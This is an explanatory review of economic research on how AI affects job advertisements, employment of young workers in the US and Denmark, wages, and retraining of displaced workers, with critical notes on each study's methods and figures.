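When Tong and colleagues added up the changes in how often employers requested each skill, computer programmers' advertisements had changed more than those of food batchmakers, who operate equipment that mixes ingredients (7.5 against 2.7). When they also accounted for how similar the skills were, batchmakers' advertisements had changed nearly five times as much as programmers' (0.082 against 0.017; the paper gives 144% more, which does not fit its own figures). Programmers' advertisements had mostly added skills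 similar to those already requested, while batchmakers' had begun to mention database administration.

The same pattern held across 727 occupations. Jobs that paid less or required less education generally moved further, although jobs requiring a master's degree or doctorate moved further than those requiring only a bachelor's. According to the University of Chicago, a later version in *Nature Communications* covers 721 occupations and reaches the same main conclusion.

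Tong and colleagues converted distance into years of education by comparing pairs of advertisements for the same occupation, where one listed every skill in the other plus some more. On average, a distance of 1 was associated with 1.84 extra years of required education. That implies about 51 days of schooling for a batchmaker and 11 for a programmer.

These figures are rough, since the correlation between distance and extra education was only 0.15. In the paper's own example, two advertisements for administrative assistants were 0.17 apart, which implies less than four months of extra schooling, but the senior post required two more years. The method also counts only formal education, so it misses what people learn at work, which the former Flash programmers had rated above classroom courses.

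Averaging may also hide change in high-skilled occupations. A programmer's position is an average of many skills, so one very unfamiliar requirement hardly moves it. Tong and colleagues checked this by looking only at the largest single leap in each occupation, and low-skilled jobs still changed more.

The finding concerns people who stay in their occupation while its requirements change. A high-skilled worker who has to change occupation may still need to learn very different skills. Tong and colleagues also checked the map against workers' actual moves between occupations. Moves were more common between occupations with similar skills, with a correlation of 0.28. Their data end before generative AI, which may since have changed high-skilled jobs more than the data show.

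### Wishes and hires

Cheng calls the number of advertisements "total hires", but an advertisement shows only what an employer would like. The firm may hire someone who lacks half the listed skills, fill several posts from one advertisement, or hire no one.

Employers choose what to mention in job advertisements for reasons other than the work itself. They omit skills they take for granted, so "uses ChatGPT" could disappear from advertisements because everyone can do it. They may also copy fashionable terms from competitors, as Gulati and colleagues acknowledge. Earlier research that Tong and colleagues cite found that employers ask for more education and experience in recessions, when they have more applicants, and less when workers are scarce.

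Advertisements also describe only the jobs that firms are trying to fill. Suppose a company has 100 accountants and ten leave. It advertises for ten replacements who can program, but only four of the people it hires can do so. All its advertisements list programming, but the new hires who can program make up only 4% of its accountants. If the company instead teaches 30 of its existing accountants to program, it may not advertise at all, and the data won't include the workers who learned the new skill.

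## Employment in occupations and firms that use AI

Payroll records show whom firms employ, unlike job advertisements, which show whom they want to hire. In the United States and Denmark, these records show no large fall in total employment since ChatGPT's release. But firms have hired fewer young people for jobs in which AI can do part of the work, and economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused.

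### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, a payroll company for American employers. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

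Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025, this shortfall was 15%.

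The next table compares employment growth in the most exposed occupations with growth in the least exposed, using firms that have been in the data since 2018. The last column adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation.

| Age | Difference in growth | Adjusted for graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points | −9.1 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
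| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the unadjusted figure for the youngest group is clearly distinguishable from zero.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured hiring and departures separately. They counted a hire when someone appeared at a firm where they had not worked the month before, and a separation when someone disappeared from a firm. Since 2022, young workers' separation rates have fallen at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so departures do not explain the employment gap between the two groups. Their hiring rates, however, have diverged.

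Separations include resignations and dismissals, so a drop in resignations could hide a rise in dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Californian research by Hyman and colleagues, who found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach from textbooks, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to calm an angry client, comes from practice. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge.

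A language model read 7,514 job descriptions and rated from 1 to 10 how much each job relied on codified knowledge and how much it relied on tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that scored high on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that scored high on tacit knowledge. After adjusting for the share of graduates, the result for older workers remains statistically significant, but the result for young workers does not, so it may only reflect a weak market for young graduates.

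Anthropic classifies chats with its chatbot Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Collaborative use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but employment of people in their forties grew about 2 percentage points more where such use was common.

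### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. One reason is that young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs was already falling relative to the least exposed before ChatGPT. This relative employment rose about 13 points early in the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. It has since fallen about 17 points further.

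In their view, if the decline were only a reversal of the pandemic boom, it would have stopped at the pre-boom level. But the figures also imply that the relative decline was about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. If AI explains the later decline, it caused almost the same yearly drop as the end of the boom had.

A second difficulty is that adjusting for education halves the gap. Among occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure made little difference. Among those where fewer than 30% do, young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. The evidence that AI exposure matters for high-skilled work is therefore weaker than the 19% suggests. However, if AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect, so Brynjolfsson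 and colleagues treat the two estimates, about 9 and 18 points, as the ends of a range.

The results also depend on the method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm, to rule out problems that affect whole firms, such as higher interest rates. In the 2025 version of the study, this comparison showed a fall in employment of about 11% for the most exposed group. With newer data and better matching of job titles to occupations, the same method gives a fall of about 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed group stayed at 10% to 12%.

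The gap is smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households nationwide. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew only 2 points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, compared with 13 points less in the ADP data. The two sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows faster growth in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference.

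Other researchers have found weaker hiring of AI-exposed young workers in the United States and Britain from 2022, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it cannot explain any weakness that began earlier that year. Remote work is another possible explanation. Using data from online professional profiles, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP's records, they found that AI exposure mattered but remote work did not.

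### Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023

Exposure scores show where firms could use AI, but not which firms use it. Statistics Denmark asks firms each year whether they use AI, and a separate register records every wage payment in the country. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study done at Denmark's central bank, combines the survey and the register to compare firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no use.

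Adopters were larger and employed more people in exposed occupations, so comparing staff numbers directly would have been misleading. Bonin and colleagues instead estimated each firm's growth path from 2021 and 2022, then measured how far it later departed from that path. For example, a firm that was growing by 10% a year and had 50 staff at the start of 2023 would have about 67 by the end of 2025 if it kept growing at that rate. If it has 59, it has grown by 18% but is 11% below its path.

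Relative to non-adopters, employment at firms that adopted AI was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff accounted for the whole gap. Their employment was about 15% below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. The number of staff hired within the past two years fell about 24% below trend, which suggests that adopters reduced hiring rather than laying people off. At adopters, employment was 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below in other occupations, and young graduates were among those most affected. Large adopters also shifted towards less exposed occupations without reducing their total staff.

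Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm's wider strategy may determine both its use of AI and its hiring. The result is also uncertain because the method projects growth from two years of recovery after the pandemic, and small firms that grew unusually fast in those years might have slowed anyway. If such firms were also more likely to adopt AI, their slowdown would look like an effect of AI. Adopters and non-adopters both followed their trends closely before 2023, but this is weak reassurance because the trends were fitted to those same years.

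The size of the estimate has also changed. In their June 2026 slides, *Prompting Change*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) put the gap after two years at about 8%, and at about 14% when they reweighted non-adopters to resemble adopters more closely.

### Why another Danish study found no effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) reached a different result with the same wage register. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, such as accounting, law, journalism and software development. They compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with those that did not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out a difference of more than 2% in total hours worked.

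| | Bonin and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 | Workplaces encouraging chatbot use in late 2024 |
| Comparison group | Firms reporting no AI use | Workplaces not encouraging it |
| Last data | Late 2025 | December 2024 |
| Employment effect | −6% after two years, −11% by late 2025 | None larger than 2% |

The extra year of data explains only part of the disagreement, because Bonin and colleagues already found a 6% gap after two years. The definitions of adoption probably matter too. Humlum and Vestergaard count a workplace as an adopter even if it began encouraging chatbots in autumn 2024 and had only months to change its hiring. In their comparison group, where employers offered no encouragement, software or training, about 41% of workers had still tried chatbots at work. Both problems would make an effect harder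 to detect. An average across workplaces of all sizes could also hide a decline at small ones.

Humlum and Vestergaard also allow adopters a separate time trend in their summary estimates, and this trend absorbs part of any effect that builds up gradually. They acknowledge this for changes of occupation, where the estimated effect by December 2024 is about 4% of a full-time job without the trend and 1.3% with it. The trend could likewise shrink the estimate of a hiring gap that widens every month, like the one in the central bank's data.

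The two studies agree more closely on how much of the national decline AI adoption explains. Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers' share of employment had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points in Denmark's exposed occupations, and calculated that adopting workplaces could account for at most 0.14 points, or just under a quarter. Bonin and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the employment decline in exposed industries to adoption. The measures differ, but in both studies adoption doesn't explain most of the decline. Another possible cause is that firms stopped hiring in anticipation of AI before they used it.

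Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Employers may therefore have responded to the gains by changing what people do rather than how many they employ.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially to move into IT support. Earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. This does not establish that AI helps people enter new fields, because people often change jobs for higher pay and the movers were not compared with people who changed occupation without using AI. The survey also sampled people working in the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so it shows who moved into them but not where people went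 after leaving.

### The dispute over wages

Most of these studies find no change in pay, although pay should eventually fall too if employers want fewer workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, but their data exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed professions. Humlum and Vestergaard, who had records of total earnings, ruled out effects larger than 2% on chatbot users' earnings.

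Bonin and colleagues also found no change in wages at adopting firms, but their slides explain that this is partly due to the study's design. If AI lowered the market salary for accountants by 5%, firms that use AI and firms that don't would both pay the lower rate, so comparing them would show no difference.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) avoid this problem by comparing occupations instead of firms. Using data on 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, they found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations where people used Claude heavily, but they detected no loss of jobs. They conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay. The estimated fall in wage growth was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect for top earners.

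Edlich and Slok seem to mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would have been, though this is unclear. They also estimate a loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which would be 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000. If the 6.7% were instead a fall in the growth rate of pay, growth of 2% a year would slow to about 1.9%, a trivial change.

The estimate can be read as an effect of AI only if pay in more and less exposed occupations would have moved together without it. That is doubtful for low-paid service jobs, where the end of pandemic labour shortages could have slowed wage growth at about the same time. Edlich and Slok's measure of AI use is also biased towards generic tasks, as is common with chat records. They work for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm with a financial interest in how investors expect AI to affect profits. The estimate may still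 be right, but their design cannot support so firm a conclusion about employers' behaviour.

European evidence seems to contradict these findings. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers at firms using AI earn more, and that adoption raised productivity by 4% without reducing employment. But these firms may have paid more before they adopted AI. In Humlum and Vestergaard's data, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but the whole difference existed before chatbots were available.

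### What workers and managers report

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans in July and August 2026 and reported the results in *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon 2026). About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion they linked to AI.

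The 3% who reported losing a job are fewer than 40 of the 1,250 people surveyed, so sampling error alone puts the range at roughly 2% to 4%. The survey covered only people with jobs, so it leaves out anyone who lost a job and was still unemployed. Some of the 6% in new kinds of job may also have left jobs that still exist. Subtracting 3% from 6% therefore doesn't give a net gain in jobs.

Gallup polled some of the people Dixon's survey left out. It asked Americans who were unemployed after a layoff to explain in their own words the main reason they were laid off. In early 2026, only 1% named AI or automation, according to James and Pendell in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. Many mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting, which may have involved AI without the employer saying so.

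*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected an increase of 0.5%.

### Displacement without dismissal

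Surveys about lost jobs miss the main change in the payroll data, which is that firms are hiring fewer people. For example, a firm with 100 programmers might lose 20 each year for ordinary reasons and normally hire 20 replacements. If it hires only ten after adopting AI, it will have 90 programmers a year later without having dismissed anyone. The people displaced by AI are ten unknown applicants, some of whom may never learn that the firm would once have hired them.

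The American figures mostly describe people like these applicants. By June 2026, nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 had moved into the 26-to-30 group, where the gap is about 5 points and may be zero. The 19% shortfall therefore compares people who are 22 to 25 now with those who were that age in 2022.

Following displaced workers from an old job to a new one, as Horton and Tambe did with Flash programmers, would therefore miss most of this effect. A better test, which none of these studies runs, would follow people from the end of their education and compare their first jobs with those of earlier graduates from the same courses.

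Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss in more exposed ones. The mix of occupations young people work in therefore changed more than the number employed. The totals do not show whether computing graduates who could not find programming jobs took the growing jobs, or whether those jobs use their skills.

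Danish central bank governor Signe Krogstrup said the lack of a clear effect on total employment suggested that people who might have joined firms adopting AI had found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). She inferred this from total employment, since nobody can identify those people in the records.

Reduced hiring may also help explain why pay has held up, as it did in Flash work once newcomers stayed away. But those newcomers chose other work, and demand for similar skills was growing. AI affects many office occupations at once, so a graduate who cannot become a programmer may also find fewer openings in related fields.

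People who don't get a first job also miss the practice that builds tacit knowledge. If that knowledge is what protects experienced workers, firms that hire few beginners now could later run short of experienced staff.

### What the data show about net labour demand

Because of the missing intercept problem, the employment gap between adopters and non-adopters does not measure how many jobs were lost. Suppose each group employs 1,000 people, and adopters then employ 50 fewer. If those 50 people join non-adopters, the groups employ 950 and 1,050, a gap of almost 10%, but total employment is unchanged. If they end up unemployed instead, the groups employ 950 and 1,000, a gap of only 5%, but total employment has fallen by 50.

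| Data | What they show about total demand | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls | Growth at continuing firms, slightly slower in exposed jobs | Few very small firms; main sample omits new and closed firms |
| American Community Survey | Employment across the whole country | Figures used here end in 2024; weighting changed |
| Danish wage register | No marked change in total employment | Cannot show the total without AI |
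| Danish AI surveys | Differences between adopters and others | Miss effects common to both |
| Occupational wages and employment (Edlich and Slok) | No relative job loss where AI use is heavy | Misses changes common to all occupations |
| Surveys of workers and executives | Few report job losses due to AI | Miss people whom firms never hired |

Denmark has the most complete records. According to Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026), 59% of firms there now use AI. Total employment has not changed markedly. Bonin and colleagues explain that the small adopters whose employment fell behind have too few workers to affect the national figure. Growth in other parts of the economy could also have offset job losses from AI.

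Humlum and Vestergaard try to close this gap with a model. They argue that AI can affect non-adopters' jobs and pay only if it first changes those of adopters, for example when an adopter expands and takes a rival's customers. Since they found no change among adopters, they conclude that the effect on everyone else must also be close to zero. They acknowledge that this argument fails if firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI. Because it depends on finding no effect among adopters, it would also fail if the central bank's newer estimate is right.

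## Displaced workers and retraining in the United States

Payroll records show few people losing a job to AI and then moving to another. To learn how such moves turn out, researchers have studied Americans who lost their jobs for any reason and people who took part in federal training programmes.

### Earnings after job loss

Workers who lose a job often earn less for years afterwards. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of this fall in earnings.

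The study measured technological change by the change in the share of an occupation's online job advertisements that listed computer or software skills. If that share rose from 30% for architects in 2007 to 70% in 2017, the occupation's exposure would be 40 percentage points. The study combined this measure with a government survey of people who had lost a job in the past three years because their employer closed, cut their position or had too little work. The table, drawn from the study's *Online Appendix* (2022), shows the difference when the lost job was in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed.

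| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Earnings in the new job, relative to the old one | −3.4% |
| Chance of moving to a lower-paid occupation (average 33.6%) | +14.6 points |
| Chance that people who changed occupation chose one with lower computer requirements | +6.6 points |
| Time out of work | No clear change |
| Chance of losing the job in the first place | No clear change |

Nearly 80% of workers who switched out of the occupations most exposed to technological change moved to one with lower computer requirements, compared with 30% of those who switched out of the least exposed occupations.

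In Braxton and Taska's model, a worker can do a job only if their skill reaches the level that its technology requires. New technology raises both that level and the pay. People already in the job can stay, but those who lose it and fall short of the new level have to take work that uses older technology. Average earnings after job loss fall if

π > γ / (γ + η)

Here π is the share of displaced workers who lack the new skills, γ is the proportional pay rise from the new technology, and η is the proportional pay cut in the older kind of work. If the new technology raises pay by 10% and the older work pays 30% less, average earnings fall once more than a quarter of displaced workers lack the new skills.

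The effect on earnings was almost identical for people with at least 14 years of education and people with less. It was also about the same for people over and under 45, whereas older Flash programmers lost more than younger ones. People who found work within seven weeks lost as much as those who took longer, so their skills had probably fallen behind while they were still employed.

The study measures rising skill requirements rather than software taking over tasks. Occupations with fast-rising requirements kept their share of employment, and their average pay grew faster than in other occupations, so occupational averages would have hidden the losses of people who had to leave. The earnings estimates also exclude the job losers, about a third of the total, who had not found work by the time of the survey.

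In the Stone Centre's *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, Braxton and Taska suggest that encouraging unemployed people to retrain may help.

### Training compared with job-search help

The main federal retraining programme operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Participants can get help looking for work, and caseworkers decide who also gets a free training course. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied 1.9 million periods of training from 2012 to 2024. They measured the return to training as the difference between trainees' later quarterly earnings and those of similar people who received only job-search help.

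Hyman and colleagues found that this return rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024 for people from occupations highly exposed to AI. (Another revision of the paper gives $900 and $2,900.) People from less exposed occupations had high returns throughout.

Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains of trainees exposed to AI mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. Courses that teach skills complementary to AI contributed less.

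Hyman and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion in the first version of the paper, from August 2025. They estimated an average return of $1,470 a quarter for exposed workers, about 25% below the return for less exposed ones. Trainees who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for exposed workers. Because that average includes workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs, the gap between them and those who avoided such jobs may be larger than 29%. Hyman and colleagues linked the high returns in recent years to a tight labour market, in which employers may give more weight to a training certificate. In the revision, they put more emphasis on the occupations trainees moved to.

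The first version also reports that each trainee's partner had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group, with a similar level of AI exposure. Hyman and colleagues matched the partners as closely as possible on age, sex, education, location and other characteristics. They did not match on past earnings, but the two groups had earned similar amounts in the three quarters before they joined, which makes the comparison more credible.

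The researchers argue that caseworkers' decisions make entry into training partly random. But if caseworkers choose the applicants who seem most likely to succeed, some of the estimated return to training comes from that selection rather than the training itself. Missing records are another weakness. Only 22% of the training periods had complete occupation codes, and the final sample contained about 108,000 of the original 1.67 million.

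### When an occupation counts as retrainable

The first version of the paper classed 25% to 40% of occupations as "AI retrainable", meaning that people who trained after leaving them earned more by moving to more AI-intensive work. The revised version also finds a large share of occupations retrainable.

A useless course could produce a similar figure. If trainees and their partners differed only by luck, half the trainees would earn more than their partner and half would have the more AI-intensive job. If pay and AI intensity were also unrelated, both would be true of about a quarter of trainees. The first version's estimate for individual trainees was 26% to 34%, depending on the exposure measure.

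Hyman and colleagues also ranked occupations with an index:

AIR = Σ (1/n) × ΔE × M

The sum covers every occupation that trainees moved to. For each occupation, n is the number of trainees who moved there, ΔE is how much more their exposure rose than their partners' did, and M is their pay gain relative to their partners, rescaled so that the worst result is 0 and the best is 1.

As printed, the formula has two problems. It divides by n, so a destination chosen by one trainee gets 100 times the weight of one chosen by 100, although the term is supposed to reflect how likely each move is. M is also never negative, so a pay cut can still add to the score. If pay changes range from a 50% loss to a 50% gain, a 10% loss has an M of 0.4. The index therefore mostly ranks occupations by whether trainees moved towards AI. Law, computing, and arts and media ranked highest, and only three broad groups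 had positive scores.

### Routine work before and after the programme

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are much less optimistic about WIOA. They examined about 23 million periods of participation from 2017 to 2023, of which only 4.5% included formal training. Their index compares each person's job before and after the programme:

I = 0.5W − 0.25C − 0.25M

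W is the change in pay, and C and M are the changes in how much routine cognitive and routine manual work the job involves. Each ranges from −1 to 1. A positive index means better pay, less routine work or both.

The median change was 0.01, or almost none. Among participants whose records were good enough to tell, 45% had returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Most of the improvement came from pay. More than 75% of trainees earned more afterwards, but only 39% moved to less cognitively routine work and 29% to less manually routine work.

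On average, trainees' jobs had become slightly more routine, with scores of 0.02 for routine cognitive work and 0.06 for routine manual work. Jacobs and Canedy call these "subdued improvements", but their formula subtracts both scores, so positive values mean more routine work.

Jacobs and Canedy also doubt that training caused the rise in pay. People often join such programmes just after their earnings have dropped. Someone who normally earns $8,000 a quarter might lose shifts, earn $5,000, take a course and then return to $8,000. That $3,000 rise might have happened without the course. Trainees had earned roughly half as much as other participants before joining, so they had more room to recover.

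To check this, Jacobs and Canedy matched trainees with similar participants who had no formal training. The trainees scored only 0.009 lower on the index. People in registered apprenticeships, which combine a job with training, scored 0.038 higher than their matches. But apprentices were younger than other participants and more likely to have a job already, and matching did not remove all of these differences. In the unmatched data, the apprentices' jobs had not become less routine, so their improvement was in pay.

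The index needs an occupation code from both before and after the programme, and only about 1% of records have both. Jacobs and Canedy repeated the analysis using industries instead of occupations, which allowed them to cover nearly half of the records. In this larger sample, 58% of trainees and 48% of others improved, compared with 61% and 58% in the smaller one.

### Why the two studies disagree

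Both studies use records from the same programme, but they differ in nearly every other choice.

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Trainees | All participants, few of them trainees |
| Outcome | Quarterly earnings | Index of pay and routine work |
| Main comparison | Similar people who got job-search help | The same person before the programme |
| Exposure | Tasks that AI could do | Routine tasks |

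Whether a career move counts as a success can depend on how exposure is measured. The most common exposed jobs among trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), while the least exposed trainees tended to be manual workers such as movers and packagers. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the most common job after training was heavy truck driver, at 16% of trainees. A cashier who becomes a truck driver has probably moved to a job less exposed to language models, but perhaps also to more routine manual work.

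Jacobs and Canedy measured how routine work is, rather than its exposure to AI, because AI exposure scores don't distinguish between AI helping workers and replacing them, and because most of their data come from before AI could have had much effect on these workers. This measure suits a study of earlier automation, but it cannot show whether the programme protects people from AI because, as they acknowledge, someone who moves to less routine work may become more exposed to AI.

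A rise in pay and a rise in routine work can cancel out in the outcome index. Before matching, trainees' pay score was 0.07 higher than other participants', which added 0.035 to the index, while their more routine jobs subtracted 0.015. A difference in the index close to zero after matching therefore does not rule out a real gain in earnings.

The comparison group explains why the two studies show different trends. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, the share of participants who improved fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023, as Hyman and colleagues' returns were reaching their peak. For example, if trainees' earnings rise by $500 and the earnings of the workers they are compared with fall by $2,500, the return to training is $3,000, although few people are doing better than before.

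A natural rebound in earnings is a serious problem for comparisons of the same person before and after training. It affects Hyman and colleagues less, because their comparison workers had similar earnings beforehand and should have rebounded too, so their study is the better evidence on pay. Still, a return of $3,000 a quarter is surprisingly large, given that earlier randomised trials of American training programmes, cited by Jacobs and Canedy, found no significant gains in employment or earnings. Differences in motivation between people who train and people who don't could explain part of the return.

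### Savings, age and transferable skills

Some displaced workers can afford a long job search or pay for a course themselves, while others have to take the first job they find. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 356 occupations on what they call adaptive capacity. The score gives equal weight to workers' savings, the density of jobs where they live, how well their skills transfer to other occupations, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

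They calculate transferability as

T = Σ E·s·(1 + g) / Σ E·(1 + g)

For each possible destination, E is the number of people employed there, s is how similar its skills are to those of the worker's occupation, and g is its projected growth over ten years. Suppose there are only two destinations. One employs 100,000 people, is projected to grow by 10% and has a similarity of 0.9, while the other employs 300,000, isn't growing and has a similarity of 0.5. T is then about 0.61, because the larger occupation lowers the average even though the smaller one is a good match.

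Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million work in occupations in the bottom quarter, mostly clerical and administrative ones. The table gives examples, with adaptive capacity as a percentile of the workforce.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 |
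| Web developers | 64% | 97 |
| Tax preparers | 62% | 30 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53% | 24 |
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 |

The analysts' score fits the record of former stock analysts, most of whom found work that used skills they already had. Translators have very high exposure and a low score, so skilled workers should not all be treated as adaptable. Accountants and computer programmers are also highly exposed but have only middling scores, because their skills are relatively specialised or their workforces older.

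The number of vulnerable workers depends on how the researchers build the index. Another version of the paper, which covers 300 occupations, reports 3.3 million instead of 6.1 million. The share of highly exposed workers with above-average capacity changes less between the versions, from 71% to 69%.

Workers exposed to AI score well mainly because they have savings and live near many jobs. Across occupations, AI exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with job density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. Savings help people get through unemployment, but Manning and Aguirre find limited evidence that savings lead to better-paid work afterwards. A high score is therefore a better sign that someone can cope with losing a job than that they can move to a new skill.

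The transferability measure also does not directly account for whether AI threatens the jobs workers might move into. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that transferable skills could help workers less if AI makes the same skills redundant in many occupations. Their scores are occupational averages, so they do not distinguish a translator with large savings from one with none.

### Trainees and displaced professionals

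The people in WIOA training are mostly not displaced professionals. In the first version of Hyman and colleagues' study, trainees had earned around $40,000 a year before training, in 2010 prices. Among Jacobs and Canedy's trainees, 62.5% had low incomes, and common destinations included truck driving, nursing and medical assistance. Such a job can pay a former cashier much more, but a financial analyst who trained as a medical assistant would probably take a big pay cut. The $3,000 return therefore can't be assumed to apply to analysts or lawyers. Hyman and colleagues say future research needs to look at workers closer to white-collar jobs.

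WIOA has a separate stream for people who have been laid off, whose situation is closer to that of displaced professionals. Only 49% of its participants improved on Jacobs and Canedy's index, compared with 66% in the stream that gives priority to disadvantaged adults. People who had a good job have more to regain. More educated participants were also less likely to improve, but after Jacobs and Canedy adjusted for previous occupation, industry, location and other characteristics, a degree was associated with better results.

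Evidence from outside the programme is divided on whether education protects people who lose their jobs. Manning and Aguirre cite an American study in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages and those who had not finished high school lost 3%. They also cite Swedish research that found smaller losses among educated workers.

Braxton and Taska's survey is more relevant to professionals than the training records are, because it covers workers who lost any kind of job. Computer requirements rose most in protective services, architecture and engineering, and business and finance, so when skilled workers lost their jobs, many were looking for work in an occupation that had changed. The survey does not show whether training would have let them stay in that occupation.

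Long retraining is also hard to judge from the WIOA studies, which follow earnings for only three or four quarters after people leave the programme. In research cited by Manning and Aguirre, displaced workers who moved to more demanding jobs took up to seven years to reach the earnings they could have expected without the job loss, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never caught up. A professional who spends two years learning a difficult new skill could therefore look like a failure in the first year back at work and still end up better off than one who took an easier job at once.
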